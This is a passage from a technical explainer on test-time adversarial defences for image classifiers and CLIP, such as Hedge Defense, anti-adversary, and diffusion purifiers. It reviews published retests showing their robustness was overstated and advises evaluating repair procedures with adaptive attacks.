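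These edits, which were not attempts at repair, show how many labels can change without any useful search. A repair procedure that changes fifty of 1,172 labels and leaves accuracy unchanged may have no more effect than a common typing mistake. The random-edit control would show this, while average accuracy would make it look as if the procedure had done almost nothing.

### Hedge Defense: lowering confidence in every label

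Many published repair methods appear to work until an attacker takes them into account. Researchers measure them by robust accuracy, the share of all test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack.

In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) propose Hedge Defense for classifiers that have had adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. They argue that this training makes the score for the true label change slowly as the pixels change, while scores for wrong labels still change quickly. A wrong prediction should therefore lose confidence more easily than a right one.

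The defence doesn't know which label is wrong, so it attacks all of them together. It adds random noise to the image, then takes 20 gradient steps to increase

−log p_1(x) − log p_2(x) − … − log p_K(x)

Each pixel's brightness may change by at most 8 levels on the 255-level scale. The resulting image's label always replaces the original label.

Wu and colleagues explain the idea with a two-label linear model. Suppose the wrong label's score leads the true label's by 0.3. Moving the image one step changes the scores in opposite directions, the wrong one by 0.4 and the true one by 0.1. The defence lowers the total of the two scores, so it lowers the wrong score, which changes faster. After one step, the true label is 0.2 ahead.

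If the true label has the steeper score, the defence lowers that score instead, and the wrong label's lead grows to 0.8. Wu and colleagues say the defence fails under this condition because it pushes in the same direction as the attack. Their measurements fit the theory, since the steeper label was generally the wrong one on images that the defence corrected and the true one on images that it damaged. But checking the condition on a new image requires knowing the true label.

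The linear model also leaves out the softmax. With two labels, the defence increases −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is 0.5, so small steps from a confidence of 0.60 would raise confidence in the leading label. The label could change only because of the random start or a step large enough to overshoot. Wu and colleagues note that, in general, the defence moves images away from uncertain predictions. A changed label is therefore weaker evidence for their theory than it first appears.

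On CIFAR-10, Hedge Defense raised the robust accuracy of the strongest model tested from 66.2% to 72.7% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. When an image counted as correct only if it survived all nine attacks in the evaluation, the gain shrank from 6.5 points to 2.5.

The Hedge Defense experiments also included the random-edit control. Against an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, random noise raised one adversarially trained model's accuracy from 53.6% to 69.3%, while Hedge Defense raised it to 74.3%. Noise alone therefore produced about three quarters of the gain. On an ordinary network attacked with DeepFool, accuracy reached 74.6% with noise and 74.7% with Hedge Defense, so the gradient steps added almost nothing.

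### The anti-adversary method: raising confidence in the current label

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) does the opposite by changing the image to raise confidence in whatever label the classifier already gives it. This should move the image away from the decision boundary and make an attack harder to find.

Raising confidence in the leading label should not change which label leads, so the method can't correct an image that is already misclassified. An attacker can therefore fool the original classifier and submit the resulting image to the defended version. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any image that fools the classifier also fools the defended version. They consider an attacker with full knowledge of the defence the least realistic case, since many commercial services hide their models.

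Even so, they report that one adversarially trained model's robust accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 60.5% to 79.2%, while its accuracy on unattacked images stayed at 88.25%. If the method doesn't change decisions, the gain must come from making the attacks less effective.

### Nine defences retested

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested both methods and seven others with attacks suited to each defence. Five of the nine used classifiers that were already robust. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

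| Defence | Originally reported | Retested | Same classifier without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra layer meant to stabilize features | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Changing the image to satisfy an attack detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Changing the image until its altered copies agree | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |

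None of the five improved on its own classifier. The other four started from classifiers with little or no robustness. The best of these used a generative model to remove noise and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but took 176 times as long to run. Adversarial training achieves well above that accuracy without any repair.

For Hedge Defense, Croce and colleagues computed the attack against a shorter version with 5 steps, averaging over several random starts, and then tested the images on the full version. Of the three classifiers, one lost two percentage points, or 20 images out of 1,000, and the other two hardly changed. By the discordant-pair calculation, that loss is clearly distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 104 images switched between right and wrong, in either direction. The retest is therefore stronger evidence that the defence doesn't help than that it does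 harm.

RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced robust accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the anti-adversary defence. AutoAttack, a stronger attack, reduced the undefended model's accuracy further, to 60.5%. RayS still removed the defence's reported advantage because it doesn't use the confidence values that the defence distorts. When confidence is close to 1 almost everywhere, an attacker who relies on it gets little guidance, although the decision boundary hasn't moved.

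The original tests overstated robustness for several reasons:

- Some researchers computed attacks against the bare classifier and only then applied the defence. The attacker had no chance to allow for it.
- By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when an attack fails. Against a robust classifier, many of the supposedly attacked images were therefore clean. On one classifier with Hedge Defense, this setting gave 69.2%, compared with 65.9% when Croce and colleagues kept the failed attacks' changes.
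- A defence that takes many optimization steps can make gradients vanish, explode or become hard to compute. The attack then fails for numerical reasons.
- Random defences give different answers each time, so a gradient from a single run may mislead the attacker.

### Defences since 2022

More recent defences have done no better against strong attacks designed for them. Su and Balogh deserve credit for attacking their own CLIP repair method as well as test-time counterattack, the earlier defence they criticise for merely moving features away from their attacked position. Liu and colleagues did the same for theirs in an appendix. The table shows robust accuracy:

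| Defence and test | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attack built for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Su and Balogh, six datasets | 76.7% | 7.2% |
| Test-time counterattack, same datasets | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, object photographs, changes up to 1 level | 98.7% | 50.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, object photographs, changes up to 4 levels | 99.4% | 1.3% |

The images in the last row were built to defeat the defence. Without the defence, CLIP labelled 81% of them correctly, and on most of them the repair itself caused the error.

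The high figures in the middle column also partly reflect how the researchers made the attacks. An attacker who computes changes from the true label leaves a clue to that label, as the earlier section on attacks explained. Liu and colleagues tested this by computing the changes from CLIP's own predictions instead. Average robust accuracy on six datasets fell from about 92% to 66.8%, just below CLIP's 67.5% on unattacked images. The defence still undid most of the damage from these attacks, but it no longer appeared to correct CLIP's original mistakes. A test that counts corrections should therefore use attacks made without the true labels.

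Many researchers still test only against attackers who don't know about the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports an average gain of 52 points for CLIP under this assumption. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) makes the same assumption and argues that it is realistic because CLIP's weights are public and users can keep their defences private. These results apply only while the defence stays secret. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) found that test-time counterattack was highly vulnerable to strong enough attacks, even when they targeted CLIP alone. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) also found that existing defences deteriorated sharply as attacks grew stronger.

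Diffusion purifiers come closest to withstanding attack. They add noise to an image, then use an image-generating model to remove it, which is meant to remove the attack too. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a first attack on one purifier left accuracy at 69% because the attack couldn't obtain useful gradients. A second attack, which computed gradients through the entire defence, reduced accuracy on 64 images that had been classified correctly to an average of 28%. The purifier still gave some protection, but the sample was small and the attack took two days on two powerful graphics processors, so a larger attack might have lowered accuracy further.

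*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why weak attacks can make these purifiers look strong. A common shortcut computes gradients as if the defence left the image unchanged. This works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which change the image little, but it gives the attacker poor directions for changing the image when the defence is a diffusion purifier, which alters even clean images considerably.

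### Attacking the repair procedure

The user should therefore attack the full procedure, including its gate and acceptance rule. An attacker may try to keep a wrong label from being corrected or to make the procedure change a correct label to a wrong one. The second aim is easy to overlook because the inputs may appear harmless when tested on the original classifier alone.

Croce and colleagues recommend trying several kinds of attack, since a different one worked best for different defences. Applied to a repair procedure, their advice gives this list:

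1. Attack the classifier alone and run the resulting inputs through the procedure, keeping the changes from attacks that failed.
2. Run a search that sees only the final label, so that distorted confidence values can't obstruct it.
3. If gradients are available, compute them through the whole procedure, averaging over any random choices.
4. Design an attack for the particular gate, edits and acceptance rule.

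An input counts as robustly correct only if it is classified correctly under every attack. The baseline is the original classifier under its own strongest attack. The user can then cross-tabulate which inputs are robustly correct with and without repair, just as for ordinary inputs.

The attacks need checking too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that unverified code and unequal computing budgets can give a false sense of security. Their benchmark ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions.

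Some results reveal a faulty attack even without a benchmark. An attacker who knows more, or may change the input more, should do at least as well. When Su and Balogh raised the limit on pixel changes from 4 levels to 127.5, the average accuracy of their defence rose from about 81% to 89%. The attacker could still have used the smaller changes, so the rise shows that the attack searched the larger range poorly.

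A procedure that fails this test may still be useful for finding suspicious inputs. In Liu and colleagues' strongest tailored attack, about 81% of the attacked images triggered the gate, but the repair gave nearly all of them the wrong label. Sending those images to a person would have been safer than relabelling them. However, that attack wasn't designed to avoid the gate. Su and Balogh created one that was, and it reduced their method's accuracy to 24.3%, so the gate needs its own test against attacks built to evade it.
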